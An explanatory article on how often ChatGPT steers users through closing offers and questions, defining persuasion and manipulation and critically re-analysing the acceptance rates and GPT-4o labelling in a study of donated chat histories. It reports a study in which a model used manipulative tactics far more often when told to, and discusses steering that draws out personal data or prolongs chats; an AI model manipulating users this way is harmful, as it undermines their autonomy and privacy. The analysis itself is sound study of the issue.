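# How often language models steer their users in conversation, and what makes users resist

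## What conversational steering is and how its success can be counted

Conversational steering is a chat system's attempt to use what it says to influence what the user does next, in the conversation or outside it. Systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. By July 2025, according to OpenAI's own figures, a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT. A user might ask such a system how a fixed-rate mortgage differs from a variable one. The system might explain the difference and then ask, "Would you like me to work out the monthly payments on your loan?" The user could accept the offer ("Yes, it's 200,000 over 25 years"), ignore it and ask what an early repayment charge is, or refuse it ("No thanks, that's all I needed").

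The system's last sentence is a closing offer, a question or proposal at the end of an answer that invites the user to continue. A closing offer is one kind of steering attempt, a message in which the system offers, asks for, recommends or argues for something the user can take up or leave. Recommending a particular lender halfway through the explanation would also have been a steering attempt. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyses ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people, but it defines steering only as a follow-up question or a request for information at the end of a reply, so its figures would not include a lender recommended in mid-answer.

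They also use the word "turn" in two ways. When they describe the size of their collection, a turn is a user's prompt and the answer to it. When they measure steering, a turn is the system's message and the user's reply to it, because only the reply shows whether the attempt to steer worked. They label each of these turns entailed if the user followed a suggestion, contradicted if the user did not follow it, and neutral if there was no suggestion to follow.

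### Steering, persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, changes a belief by argument. The mortgage system would be persuading if it argued that a fixed rate suits a household with no slack in its budget and showed the calculations. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's judgement, as the system would if it falsely warned that a good rate was about to expire. An offer to work out monthly payments proposes a next step that the user can decline without losing anything, so it is neither persuasion nor manipulation.

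Not all authors use the words this way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines persuasion as any influence directed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as a harmful subset of it. It uses "rational persuasion" for the narrow sense, in which the persuader's goals are open and the person can examine the facts and reasons and reject them. It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are laid out. It defines deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

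Other definitions depend on awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also stresses that manipulation often works covertly. But awareness is an awkward test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, people readily call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and both are hard to miss. The entry sorts most theories of manipulation into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It reports no consensus, and some philosophers deny that any definition could cover all the cases.

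The disagreement affects which chat systems count as manipulative. A system that repeats its offer after every answer does so openly, so it isn't manipulative if manipulation must be covert, but it might be if manipulation is a form of pressure. Some philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry would look instead for a hidden intention. The mortgage user can see the offer but may not know, for example, that the loan figures will go to a lender.

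Steering can also be welcome help. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges a person to stand up. The nudge may serve the person's interests if the agent is responding to vital signs that suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a transcript will often not show the nudge's purpose, and counting steering attempts does not measure how many are harmful.

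### Attempts, acceptances and excess uptake

Studies of steering report four quantities that are easy to confuse: how often the system tries to steer users, how often users accept, how much more often they act than they would have otherwise, and how often they notice the attempt.

Take 100 answers about mortgages, each of which gets a reply. In 40 of them the system closes by offering to work out the payments, so it makes an attempt in 40% of turns. Of the 40 users who get the offer, 24 take it up and 16 ignore or refuse it. The acceptance rate is the share of attempts that succeed:

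acceptance rate = entailed turns / (entailed turns + contradicted turns) = 24 / (24 + 16) = 60%

The acceptance rate excludes the 60 neutral turns because users can't accept an offer the system didn't make. Dividing by all 100 turns gives 24%, which is a good measure of how much of the conversation follows the system's suggestions. But this figure rises whenever the system makes more offers, even if users are no more willing to accept them. When a study reports that steering has grown, it helps to check which of the two figures rose.

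Akbulut and colleagues similarly separate frequency from success, calling them propensity and efficacy. A model used manipulative tactics far more often when they told it to than when they gave it only a goal, but the extra tactics often made no significant difference to what participants believed or did.

Acceptance also says nothing about what would have happened without the offer. People who ask about mortgages tend to have a loan in mind, and perhaps half of them would have asked for the monthly payments even if the answer had stopped at the explanation. That half is the baseline. Excess uptake measures what the offer added, as a share of the people who would not have acted without it:

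excess uptake = (rate with steering − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 20%

Of the 40 people, 20 would have asked anyway, and 4 of the other 20 asked because of the offer. The acceptance rate is therefore 60% (24 of 40), but the excess uptake is only 20% (4 of 20).

Economists know this formula as the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in 2007 in work on biased news and voting. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the rate as a conditional probability:

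θ = P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0)

Here Y(1) is 1 if a person acts after receiving the message, and Y(0) is 1 if the same person acts without it. The condition Y(0) = 0 leaves out people who would act anyway, since messaging them would be "preaching to the converted". Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so θ cannot be calculated directly from data. But if the message doesn't stop anyone from acting who otherwise would, θ equals the formula for excess uptake, which needs only the share of people who act with the message and the share who act without it.

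Subtracting the baseline, which gives ten percentage points here, instead measures how many people the message moved. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, observe that this number can be small either because few people were left to persuade or because the message worked on few of those who were. A rise from 90% to 92% is only two points, but its excess uptake is also 20%. They also define a backward rate, which divides the same gain by the share of people who acted after the message. For the mortgage offer that is 4 out of 24, meaning the offer would have caused one in six of the logged acceptances.

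The condition that the message puts nobody off may not hold for chat systems. If 2 of the 20 users who would have asked for their payments anyway take offence at the message and leave, it must have won over 6 of the other 20 to reach the same total of 24. The true rate is then 30%, but the formula still gives 20%. Jun and Lee show that in such cases the formula gives a lower bound on the true rate, provided that the message did not lower the overall rate.

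Another problem with closing offers is that some users never read that far. If only half of the 40 did, and readers are otherwise like everyone else, then 70% of them must have asked for their payments to bring the overall rate to 60%. Excess uptake among readers would be 40%. Jun and Lee treat the general case, in which researchers know who was sent a message but not who took it in, and the simple comparison gives a lower bound there too.

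A company that runs a chat system could measure the baseline by deleting the closing offer from a random half of its answers and counting how many users still ask for the payments. Outside researchers who have only transcripts cannot do this. Karnam and colleagues count attempts and acceptances with no baseline, so their results show how often users go along with ChatGPT, but not how often ChatGPT changed what they did. If a new version of a model reached some users earlier than others, the methods in Jun and Lee might help, but only assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

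Experiments have a comparison group, but that group may also be influenced. The control group in Akbulut and colleagues' study read cards that argued mostly for one side, so the study compares talking with a model to reading one-sided text. The cards worked unusually well in the health experiments, which may partly explain why the model looked weakest there.

Researchers need to measure separately whether users notice the steering. A user may notice the offer but not its purpose, and a reply such as "Yes, it's 200,000 over 25 years" reads the same whether or not the user knows where the figures will go. Researchers therefore have to ask users what they noticed, and the question may itself make them suspicious.

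### What people do, what they report and what they intend

Studies of steering rely on three kinds of evidence: records of what people did, what people say they did, and what they say they would do. These can differ even when everyone answers honestly.

Self-reports depend on people's memory and their willingness to admit things. Karnam and colleagues want behavioural data alongside surveys because, according to work they cite, people underreport how much they use AI in order to make a good impression, a tendency called social desirability. But people also behave differently when they know researchers are recording them, which is known as the observer effect. WildChat, a large public collection of conversations, came from a chat service whose users knew in advance that their conversations would be shared. Karnam and colleagues instead asked people to request their existing ChatGPT histories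 under European data protection law and donate them.

Even a complete chat history records only the conversation. It can show that the user asked for the monthly payments, but not whether the user then signed a mortgage, or why.

Stated intentions are easier to collect than evidence of behavior, but they are a less direct measure of what people do. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring*, asked 158 people to imagine themselves in situations such as choosing a large pizza against dietary advice. A chatbot then objected to the choice, and the participants rated its message and their own intentions, but did not have to act on them.

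In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, conversation with a model did not consistently affect people's stated intentions more than what they did with their money. In the public policy experiments, it had more effect than the cards on beliefs and on willingness to sign a petition, but not on donations from participants' bonus pay. In the finance experiments, the model again had more effect on beliefs, and participants were more likely to stake bonus money on their chosen investments, but they were not significantly more willing to talk to a professional adviser. In the health experiments, only beliefs differed. A study that measured just one of these outcomes could have reported either success or failure, depending on which one it measured.

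### Reactance

People who feel that a message threatens their freedom to choose may become irritated and resist it, a response psychologists call reactance. Cox and colleagues note that reactance can go beyond defensiveness, and that advice to eat more healthily may make people more determined to stick with their original meal, as a way to reassert their autonomy.

Reactance is only one reason to resist. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists threats to freedom alongside reluctance to change and concern about deception. A user who turns down an offer may not be resisting anything. Someone who replies "No thanks, that's all I needed" probably doesn't need more help.

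Researchers usually measure reactance by questionnaire, because a refusal looks much the same whatever its cause. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, averaged people's agreement with four statements about anger, such as "This message makes me feel irritated", and three about negative thoughts. A separate scale measured the threat to freedom. One of its four items is "The message tried to manipulate me", so a high score may reflect suspicion of the sender as well as a feeling of pressure.

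Wording can raise or lower reactance. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, a chatbot that bluntly told people what they should not eat and what to eat instead provoked more reactance and weaker intentions to comply than one that politely asked whether they had considered a lighter meal. However, participants found the polite version dull. Reminding people that they are free to refuse may work better than politeness. The same paper describes earlier work by Carpenter and Pascual, who found that a direct request followed by such a reminder led to more compliance than either a plain direct request or a polite one.

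An offer like "Would you like me to work out the monthly payments?" leaves the choice with the user, so it might cause little reactance, at least the first time. The pizza experiment cannot confirm this because its chatbot opposed something the person already meant to do, whereas the mortgage user had no plan that the offer could contradict.

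## Labelling turns as entailed, contradicted or neutral

To find out how often users follow ChatGPT's suggestions, Karnam and colleagues needed many ordinary conversations and a way to label hundreds of thousands of replies, too many for a team to read.

### The donated histories

The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to report that they used ChatGPT, and they needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity on it. Article 15(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that companies process about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of what ChatGPT had stored in its memory about 80 of these participants, cites this right. Participants requested their copy from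 OpenAI and uploaded it to a website the researchers had built. They received $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 more for optional files.

The conversation file records when each message was sent and which model wrote each answer, so researchers can follow one person across several versions of ChatGPT. People donated their files between July 2025 and January 2026, and the conversations date back to December 2022. Most conversations therefore took place before the donors had heard of the study, although donors could presumably have deleted embarrassing ones before requesting the file.

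The full collection, which the researchers call InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns, counting each prompt and its answer as one turn. The analysis excludes conversations that were too long for the model that did the labelling, and cases where that model's output had an invalid format. Karnam and colleagues also dropped the months before January 2023 and after October 2025, when too few donors were active. That left about 135,000 conversations and 756,000 turns. The missing 3,000 or so conversations must have averaged around 20 turns each, compared with six in the full collection, so the analysis leaves out some of the longest conversations, in which ChatGPT had the most chances to steer.

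Of the donors, 149 live in the United States and 151 in Germany, Italy, Spain or France. About 61% are men, 44% are aged 25 to 34, and only four people are 65 or older. Almost a third pay for ChatGPT Plus. The donors are also heavy users, with an average of 461 conversations each. By comparison, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a privacy study from 2026, gathered histories from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, who averaged about 162 conversations each. That study required much less activity, removing only people who had sent ten messages or fewer, and it calculated the average before removing them.

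Requiring users to have had 100 conversations could affect the results on steering, because someone who found ChatGPT's offers irritating might have given up after 20 and so been excluded. Karnam and colleagues concede that 300 users is a small number, and they present their findings as signs of broader trends, not as precise estimates for the population.

The obvious alternative was WildChat, the public collection whose users knew that their conversations would be shared. It is far larger, with 2.6 million users, but nearly 95% of them had a single conversation. Only 837 would have met the eligibility rules for InVivoGPT. Karnam and colleagues drew 300 of those at random and compared them with their own donors:

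| | WildChat, 300 heavy users | InVivoGPT, 300 donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Turns | 327,597 | 825,672 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average days between first and last use | 333 | 714 |

For steering, the number of turns per conversation matters most, because the data can show whether a suggestion succeeded only if the user writes again. Excluding the last answer of each conversation, WildChat's heavy users replied to about 202,000 answers and the InVivoGPT donors to about 687,000. WildChat's users were on a third-party website built on OpenAI's models and may have gone there for quick or one-off tasks, so the comparison does not prove that being watched made them terse. Karnam and colleagues report no steering labels for WildChat, so the two groups' acceptance rates have not been compared.

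### From textual entailment to a label for steering

Textual entailment is a standard task in language processing. Given two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, the task is to judge whether a person who read the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. This is looser than logical entailment, because a reasonable inference is enough. The premise "Two men are playing football in the park" entails the hypothesis that some men are playing a sport. It contradicts the hypothesis that both men are asleep. It leaves open whether they are brothers, and researchers call that case neutral.

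Choosing a label takes judgement even when the sentences are simple. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced a widely used collection of such pairs, shows the labels five people chose for each of its printed examples. For a sentence about a happy woman in a fairy costume, three chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

Karnam and colleagues treat steering as a task of this kind. Their premise is a message from ChatGPT followed by the user's reply. Their hypothesis is that the user accepted the follow-up that ChatGPT proposed, or provided the information it requested. To give each turn one of the three steering labels, they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, as a model annotator, a language model that labels transcripts in place of human coders. They chose an OpenAI model partly for privacy, since OpenAI already had the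 conversations. They also used a version of the service whose data OpenAI does not use to improve its models.

Suppose the mortgage user from the earlier example has a conversation in which ChatGPT gives six answers. The labels would come out like this:

| How ChatGPT's answer ends | What the user does next | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An offer to work out the monthly payments | Gives the size and length of the loan | Entailed |
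| An offer to compare a 30-year loan | Asks what an early repayment charge is | Contradicted |
| An explanation of the charge, with no offer or question | Asks whether the charge still applies after five years | Neutral |
| A question about which lender the user has in mind, because the rules differ | Names the lender | Entailed |
| An offer to draft an email to the lender | Declines, and asks how long approval takes | Contradicted |
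| An offer to list the documents that the lender will want | Closes the window | None |

Two of the four labelled attempts succeeded, so the acceptance rate is 50%.

The researchers also label whole conversations. A conversation is entailed if it has at least one entailed turn, and contradicted if it has at least one contradicted turn and no entailed turns. The rest are neutral. The mortgage conversation is entailed, and would still be entailed if the user had ignored everything after the first offer. Across the dataset, 18.3% of turns are entailed, 24.6% contradicted and 57.1% neutral, but 30.1% of conversations are entailed.

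The share of conversations counted as entailed depends heavily on their length. If each reply independently had an 18.3% chance of being entailed, 18% of two-turn conversations and 64% of six-turn conversations would count as entailed. Real replies are not independent, but longer conversations still give users more chances to accept a suggestion. The share can therefore rise because conversations are getting longer, even if users are no more willing to follow suggestions.

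### What counts as following a suggestion

In the mortgage conversation, one of the two entailed turns is the user naming a lender. ChatGPT asked because it needed the name to answer the user's question, and the user replied because they wanted the answer, so it is hard to see who steered whom. The hypothesis explicitly counts providing requested information as success, so the reply gets the same label as accepting an offer the user had never thought of. Excluding that turn lowers the example's acceptance rate from 50% to 33%.

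People probably answer most clarifying questions, because they want the task done. A model that asked more clarifying questions would therefore score higher on acceptance without being better at steering users in a new direction. The published results do not separate clarifying questions from offers. Separating them would require a fourth label or a second pass over the entailed turns.

The contradicted turns also mix different kinds of behaviour. In one row of the table the user "declines", and in another the same user asks about something else. Both replies get the same label because neither supports the hypothesis that the user accepted. But a person who writes "No thanks" has read the offer and turned it down, while a person who asks about repayment charges may have skipped the last line of the answer. Karnam and colleagues describe contradicted turns both as rejected attempts and as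 suggestions that participants chose not to follow, and both descriptions imply a decision that some users never made. The 24.6% figure is a fair measure of how many attempts failed, but not of how much users resist.

GPT-4o also judges each offer only by the user's next reply. If the mortgage user ignored the offered comparison with a 30-year loan, asked two questions about charges and then wrote "OK, show me the 30-year one", the turn containing the offer would still count as contradicted, even though the user eventually accepted it. This probably happens most often when an answer raises several points and the user deals with them in order.

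In ordinary entailment work, a "neutral" label means that the premise leaves the hypothesis open, but here it means that ChatGPT made no suggestion. The difference matters when, for example, ChatGPT offers to compare a 30-year loan and the user replies, "Would that cost more overall?" The user might be interested or might be raising an objection, so an annotator following the ordinary definition could reasonably choose neutral. Under the steering definition, neutral must be wrong because ChatGPT made an offer, but neither of the other labels fits well. If GPT-4o applies the ordinary meaning in such cases, it will count too few steering attempts. How likely this is depends on the wording of the prompt, which Karnam and colleagues included in their code release.

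The labels don't show what the user would have done without the steering attempt. Apart from labelling errors, the acceptance rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of labelled attempts that changed what the user did next.

### Users who leave after an offer

The last row of the mortgage example has no label because a final answer has no reply to use as the premise. The researchers also restrict the steering analysis to conversations with more than one turn. The analysis therefore leaves out every user who read one answer, saw an offer and left, as well as any offer in the final answer of a longer conversation. These offers most plainly failed to keep the conversation going, but none of them lowers the acceptance rate.

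A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. From the shares above, the acceptance rate is 18.3 / (18.3 + 24.6), or 42.7%. Take 100 conversations of six turns, the average length in the donated data. Users reply to 500 of the 600 answers. If those replies follow the overall pattern, ChatGPT makes a suggestion in 42.9% of the 500 answers, which is 214.5 suggestions, and users accept 91.5 of them. Now suppose that the 100 final answers contain suggestions equally often. That adds 42.9 suggestions that nobody took up in the conversation:

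acceptance rate including departures = 91.5 / (214.5 + 42.9) = 35.5%

This is an illustration, not a corrected result, because nobody has counted how many final answers contain offers. If they contain offers half as often as other answers, perhaps because a finished task leaves less to propose, the rate would be 38.8%. Conversation length also varies a lot around the average, and the final answer makes up a smaller share of longer conversations. The same assumptions give 38.4% for a ten-turn conversation.

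Whether a departure is a failure is also debatable. A user who closes the window after an offer to list documents may have everything they came for, or may start a new conversation about documents the next morning. If the model suggested telephoning the lender, the user might have left to make the call. A study of whether offers prolong conversations should include departures in the denominator, but researchers cannot tell from a chat history how to count them when studying whether suggestions influence what people do afterwards.

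### How often GPT-4o chooses the right label

To check GPT-4o's labels, Karnam and colleagues took a random sample of 50 conversations, containing 262 turns. Two of the researchers labelled the sample independently, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's steering labels matched the final human labels 75% of the time, slightly below its average of 76.8% across the six things it labelled, which included the topic of a conversation and whether users disclosed personal data.

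The two human annotators agreed with each other much better than that. Their score on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck, was 0.834. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Karnam and colleagues note that their agreement scores are close to GPT-4o's accuracy, and conclude that the labelling is almost as hard for people as it is for the model. But the two figures are on different scales, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and accuracy does not.

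Kappa and accuracy can be roughly compared on the same scale. If labels in the sample occurred as often as in the full dataset, two annotators labelling at random in those proportions would agree 42% of the time (0.183² + 0.246² + 0.571²). The human annotators' kappa of 0.834 then corresponds to raw agreement of about 90%, compared with GPT-4o's accuracy of 75%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57. So the model was noticeably worse at this task than the people were.

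Dash and colleagues found a similar gap on a different task. Two researchers labelled 100 of ChatGPT's stored memories for personal data. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average.

An error rate of 25% doesn't necessarily distort the overall shares, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. What matters is which labels GPT-4o confuses, and Karnam and colleagues do not report this. One simple assumption is that the model is right 75% of the time whatever the true label, and that its errors fall evenly on the other two labels, 12.5% on each. The share of turns with a given label is then

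reported share = 0.75 × true share + 0.125 × (1 − true share)

which rearranges to

true share = (reported share − 0.125) / 0.625

Correcting the shares with the published figures changes them from 18.3% entailed, 24.6% contradicted and 57.1% neutral to about 9.3%, 19.4% and 71.4%. Acceptance falls from 42.7% to about 32%. The entailed share halves because most turns are truly neutral, so mislabelling even a small fraction of them produces many false acceptances. In every 100 turns, 18.3 would be labelled entailed, but only 7 of those labels would be correct.

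This too is only an illustration, and its assumption probably overstates GPT-4o's errors. To label a neutral turn as entailed, the model has to see the user accepting a suggestion that was never made, which should be less common than errors on borderline cases. Many answers end with a line such as "Let me know if you have any other questions". If GPT-4o treats that as a suggestion and a human doesn't, the model will label the turn contradicted whenever the user moves on to something else. Such errors make the measured acceptance rate too low. If 10 of the 24.6 contradicted turns in every 100 were neutral, the acceptance rate would be 56%, well above the published figure.

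The accuracy figure is uncertain because at most 212 of the 262 turns in the sample, those that weren't final answers, can have had a reply to judge, and turns from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. The true accuracy could plausibly be 70% or 80%, which would imply acceptance rates of 26% and 36% respectively if errors are evenly spread. If the assumptions here about departures and evenly spread errors both hold, acceptance is about 27%.

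If the error rate stays the same, label errors distort comparisons over time less than they distort the overall level. With evenly spread errors, a true rise of 10 percentage points in entailed turns would appear as a rise of 6.25 points, so the data would understate the change. But the error rate may have changed, because the style of ChatGPT's answers changed as OpenAI replaced its models, and GPT-4o may be better at recognising an offer in its own style than in an older model's. A validation sample of 50 conversations is too small to test the error rate in each period separately.

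The rule for labelling conversations makes errors more serious, because one false acceptance is enough to label a whole conversation entailed. If GPT-4o wrongly found an acceptance in 12.5% of replies, independently each time, it would label almost half of all six-turn conversations entailed even if nobody in them had accepted anything. Only 30.1% of conversations have that label. Some of the difference is because many conversations are shorter than the average, but the figure is another reason to think the errors are not spread so evenly.

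Karnam and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may mislabel some cases and recommend that future work add other annotation methods. The 262 turns they already labelled by hand could narrow the range considerably. A table of how often GPT-4o confused each label with each of the others would show whether the published acceptance rate is more likely to be too high or too low.

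## How often 300 ChatGPT users followed the model's suggestions

ChatGPT made a suggestion in 42.9% of the labelled turns, and the donors followed 42.7% of those suggestions. The similarity between the two percentages is a coincidence, and errors in GPT-4o's labels affect both.

Karnam and colleagues also give figures for whole conversations of more than one turn. ChatGPT made no suggestions in 39.7% of them. In 30.2% it made suggestions but the user followed none, and in 30.1% the user followed at least one. So ChatGPT made suggestions in about 60% of these conversations, and users followed at least one in about half of those.

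Acceptances cluster in certain conversations. The donors replied to about 621,000 answers. If 18.3% of those replies were acceptances, there were about 114,000 acceptances in at most 41,000 conversations, or an average of at least 2.8 in each conversation that had any. Attempts cluster too. ChatGPT made at least two per conversation on average, but none in 39.7% of conversations. One would expect this if some tasks need a lot of back and forth. For example, a user may answer ten questions in a row about rent and income to get a household budget, but be asked none when they want a paragraph translated.

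The donors also differ widely in how much they use ChatGPT. The number of conversations per person has a standard deviation of 531, which is more than the average, so a minority of heavy users probably supply much of the data. The 42.7% acceptance rate is for all donors' turns pooled together, so a typical donor's rate could be quite different.

### Companions, assistants and advisors

GPT-4o also labelled each turn by the role the user gave ChatGPT. An advisor offers expertise or guidance, an assistant carries out instructions, and a companion takes part in social or emotional exchanges. Karnam and colleagues then compare steering across the roles, counting conversations:

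| Role | Share of all turns | Entailed conversations | Contradicted conversations | Success where ChatGPT made an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 14.2% | 42.3% | No figure given | At least 42% |
| Assistant | 38.1% | 34.4% | 30.1% | 53% |
| Advisor | 47.6% | 25.3% | 55.6% | 31% |

The last column is the number of entailed conversations divided by the number of entailed plus contradicted ones. It resembles the acceptance rate but counts conversations instead of suggestions. For companions, the figure is at least 42%, which is what it would be if all the remaining companion conversations contained a failed attempt.

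Karnam and colleagues take the companion figure as a sign that people in personal or emotional conversations are more likely to follow suggestions. But 43.3% of companion conversations are roleplay and another 24.3% concern mental health, and these two topics need separate figures. In roleplay, if ChatGPT describes a locked door and asks what the player does next, the player's answer makes the turn entailed, although answering such questions is part of playing the game. In a mental health conversation, a question such as "How long have you felt this way?" could lead a person to talk about something they had not planned to mention, which is much closer to what worries people about steering.

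Some of the difference between roles may also be due to when the conversations took place. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion in a given month rose from about 40% in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Companion conversations are therefore more recent on average, and ChatGPT made more suggestions in the later months whatever its role.

Advisor conversations are at the other extreme, with a low share of successes even though ChatGPT made an attempt in about 81% of them, compared with 64.5% of assistant conversations. Karnam and colleagues say the low share indicates that participants use ChatGPT as an expert. But that could just as easily have explained a high share, since people often let an expert lead the conversation.

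A better explanation may be that people who want advice arrive with their own questions. Health makes up 20.8% of advisor conversations and finance 15.7%. Someone who has just learned what an early repayment charge is may next want to know whether it applies to them, and an offer to compare two loans doesn't help with that. They also don't need to reply to get a complete explanation of the charge. When ChatGPT acts as an assistant, it often needs a reply to finish the task, such as when it has to know who an email is for before writing it. Email drafting is the largest topic in assistant conversations, at 11.3%. Users may therefore follow assistants' suggestions more often than advisors' because assistants ask more questions that users need to answer, even if users are equally willing to accept optional offers in both roles.

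The advisor figures also don't show that people reject ChatGPT's advice. If a user took the advice on a sore knee but ignored the offer of a four-week exercise plan, GPT-4o would label the turn "contradicted."

The role figures also can't match both overall figures if each conversation belongs to only one of the three roles. Weighted by each role's share of turns, they give an entailed share of 31.2%, close to the overall 30.1%. But they give a contradicted share of at least 37.9%, even if no companion conversation was contradicted, compared with 30.2% overall. Lowering that share to 30.2% would require almost as many companion conversations as advisor ones, and the entailed share would then be about 33% or more.

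The groups probably overlap. A person upset about a debt might ask for comfort and then for a repayment plan, so one conversation has both companion and advisor turns. If it counts under both roles, long conversations get extra weight, and they are less often neutral. That would help explain the high contradicted share, but it should also raise the entailed share, because long conversations are the most likely to contain an acceptance. Alternatively, each role's turns may have their own label, in which case the debt conversation could be entailed as companionship and contradicted as advice. Karnam and colleagues describe neither rule, though their released code may show which one they used. For now, the order of the roles is more credible than the exact percentages, and the advisor figures are the least reliable.

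### The rise after GPT-4o

Users followed a suggestion in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o, and the share then rose to almost 50%. Karnam and colleagues conclude that the new model made suggestions more often and that participants were more likely to follow them. The falling share of neutral conversations supports the first claim. But more frequent suggestions could account for the whole rise, even if participants were no more likely to follow each one.

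Suppose that ChatGPT makes an average of m attempts per conversation, scattered at random, so that the number in any one conversation follows a Poisson distribution. If users accept each attempt with probability p, the average number of acceptances is pm, and the chance of having none is exp(−pm). So:

share of conversations with an acceptance = 1 − exp(−pm)

If p stays at 0.43, a share of 11% requires an m of about 0.27, or roughly one attempt in every four conversations. A share of 50% requires about 1.6 attempts per conversation, so about six times as many attempts would explain the rise from 11% to 50%.

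Greater willingness alone could explain the rise in the share only if users had been very unwilling at first. With the number of attempts fixed, p would have to rise sixfold, and since it can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 17% or lower. To finish at 43%, it would have started at about 7%. It is more plausible that both attempts and willingness increased. For example, the share would also rise sixfold if ChatGPT tripled its attempts and users became twice as willing.

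Longer conversations could also explain some of the extra attempts. If conversations doubled in length, ChatGPT would make six times as many suggestions per conversation by making only three times as many per answer.

However, the overall figures show that attempts cluster in some conversations, which the Poisson model doesn't account for. At an average of two attempts per conversation, it predicts that only 14% of conversations would have none, but the actual figure is 39.7%. A negative binomial distribution allows for clustering and can match both the average and the share of conversations with none. Under this distribution, with acceptance still at 43%, attempts would have to rise from about 0.3 to 2.8 per conversation, because many of the extra attempts occur in conversations where the user has already accepted one. This ninefold increase is large but not absurd for a system that went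 from rarely ending with a question to doing so routinely.

Karnam and colleagues offer further evidence that users became more willing to follow suggestions. They count how many participants each month had at least one entailed conversation and how many had at least one contradicted conversation. The first group was smaller before GPT-4o and had caught up by early 2025. But both counts rise as the model makes more suggestions, so the gap can close without anyone becoming more willing. If every participant gets one suggestion a month and accepts it with a probability of 43%, then 43% of them have an entailed conversation and 57% a contradicted one. If they each get ten suggestions in ten separate conversations, both figures exceed 99%.

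A monthly acceptance rate would be a much better test, and Karnam and colleagues already have the labels to calculate it. If that rate stayed near 43%, the rise came from more attempts or longer conversations. If it climbed, either users changed or ChatGPT got better at offering things they wanted.

Participants also used GPT-4o for different things than GPT-3.5, the earlier default model. Roleplay's share of conversations rose by 186% and programming's fell by 52%. The change in roles probably explains only a small part of the rise in the entailed share, even though roleplay invites answers. If every conversation had switched from advisor to companion, the entailed share would have risen by only 17 percentage points, based on the role figures above, but it rose by nearly 40. The average participant's companion turns grew only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the total, so most of the rise must have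 happened within roles.

It isn't entirely clear whether the 11% and the 50% are shares of conversations or of turns. The paper's text and the chart's axis give them as shares of conversations, but the chart's caption in the version that Karnam and colleagues published in April 2026 describes an average percentage of turns per participant. They also write that neutral conversations remained the majority throughout. If that were so, and almost half of conversations were entailed, hardly any could have been contradicted. Karnam and colleagues probably mixed up the two measures, since the statement about the majority fits turns, of which 57.1% are neutral overall, while the rise fits conversations. If the 50% did refer to turns, the change would be far more dramatic, because users would be following a suggestion in half of their replies.

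OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025, and the data run to October, so the last part of the series can't be due to GPT-4o.

### Human-like language, personal data and longer conversations

Karnam and colleagues find that entailed conversations are more likely than others to contain human-like language from ChatGPT and personal data from the user, and that conversations with steering run longer. Most of these differences would appear even if ChatGPT were not using warm, chatty language to draw users out and keep them talking.

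Human-like language from ChatGPT occurs in more than 80% of entailed conversations. It occurs in 47.1% of ChatGPT's messages overall, so if one such message is enough for a conversation to count and messages are independent, 85% of conversations with three answers would count. An offer such as "Would you like me to work out the monthly payments?" can make a message count as human-like by itself, because it contains a first-person pronoun. Claims to personhood like this are the most common human-like feature, found in about two thirds of human-like messages. Such offers may be part of why human-like language rose from 30% to around 60% of ChatGPT's turns after mid-2024, when ChatGPT also began making more of them.

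Users reveal personal data in about 60% of entailed conversations and about 40% of contradicted ones. The second figure is close to the 35% for all conversations, though Karnam and colleagues call it surprising. Differences in conversation length could explain the gap between 40% and 60%. Personal data appear in 22% of turns, so if turns were independent, 39% of two-turn conversations and 63% of four-turn conversations would contain some.

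Accepting a suggestion sometimes means disclosing something, because the information ChatGPT asks for is often personal. A user who replies "Yes, it's 200,000 over 25 years" accepts the offer and reveals a financial detail in the same sentence. The link between following suggestions and disclosing information therefore doesn't show that people who follow suggestions become more trusting. It still matters for privacy, since a system that asks more questions will collect more data.

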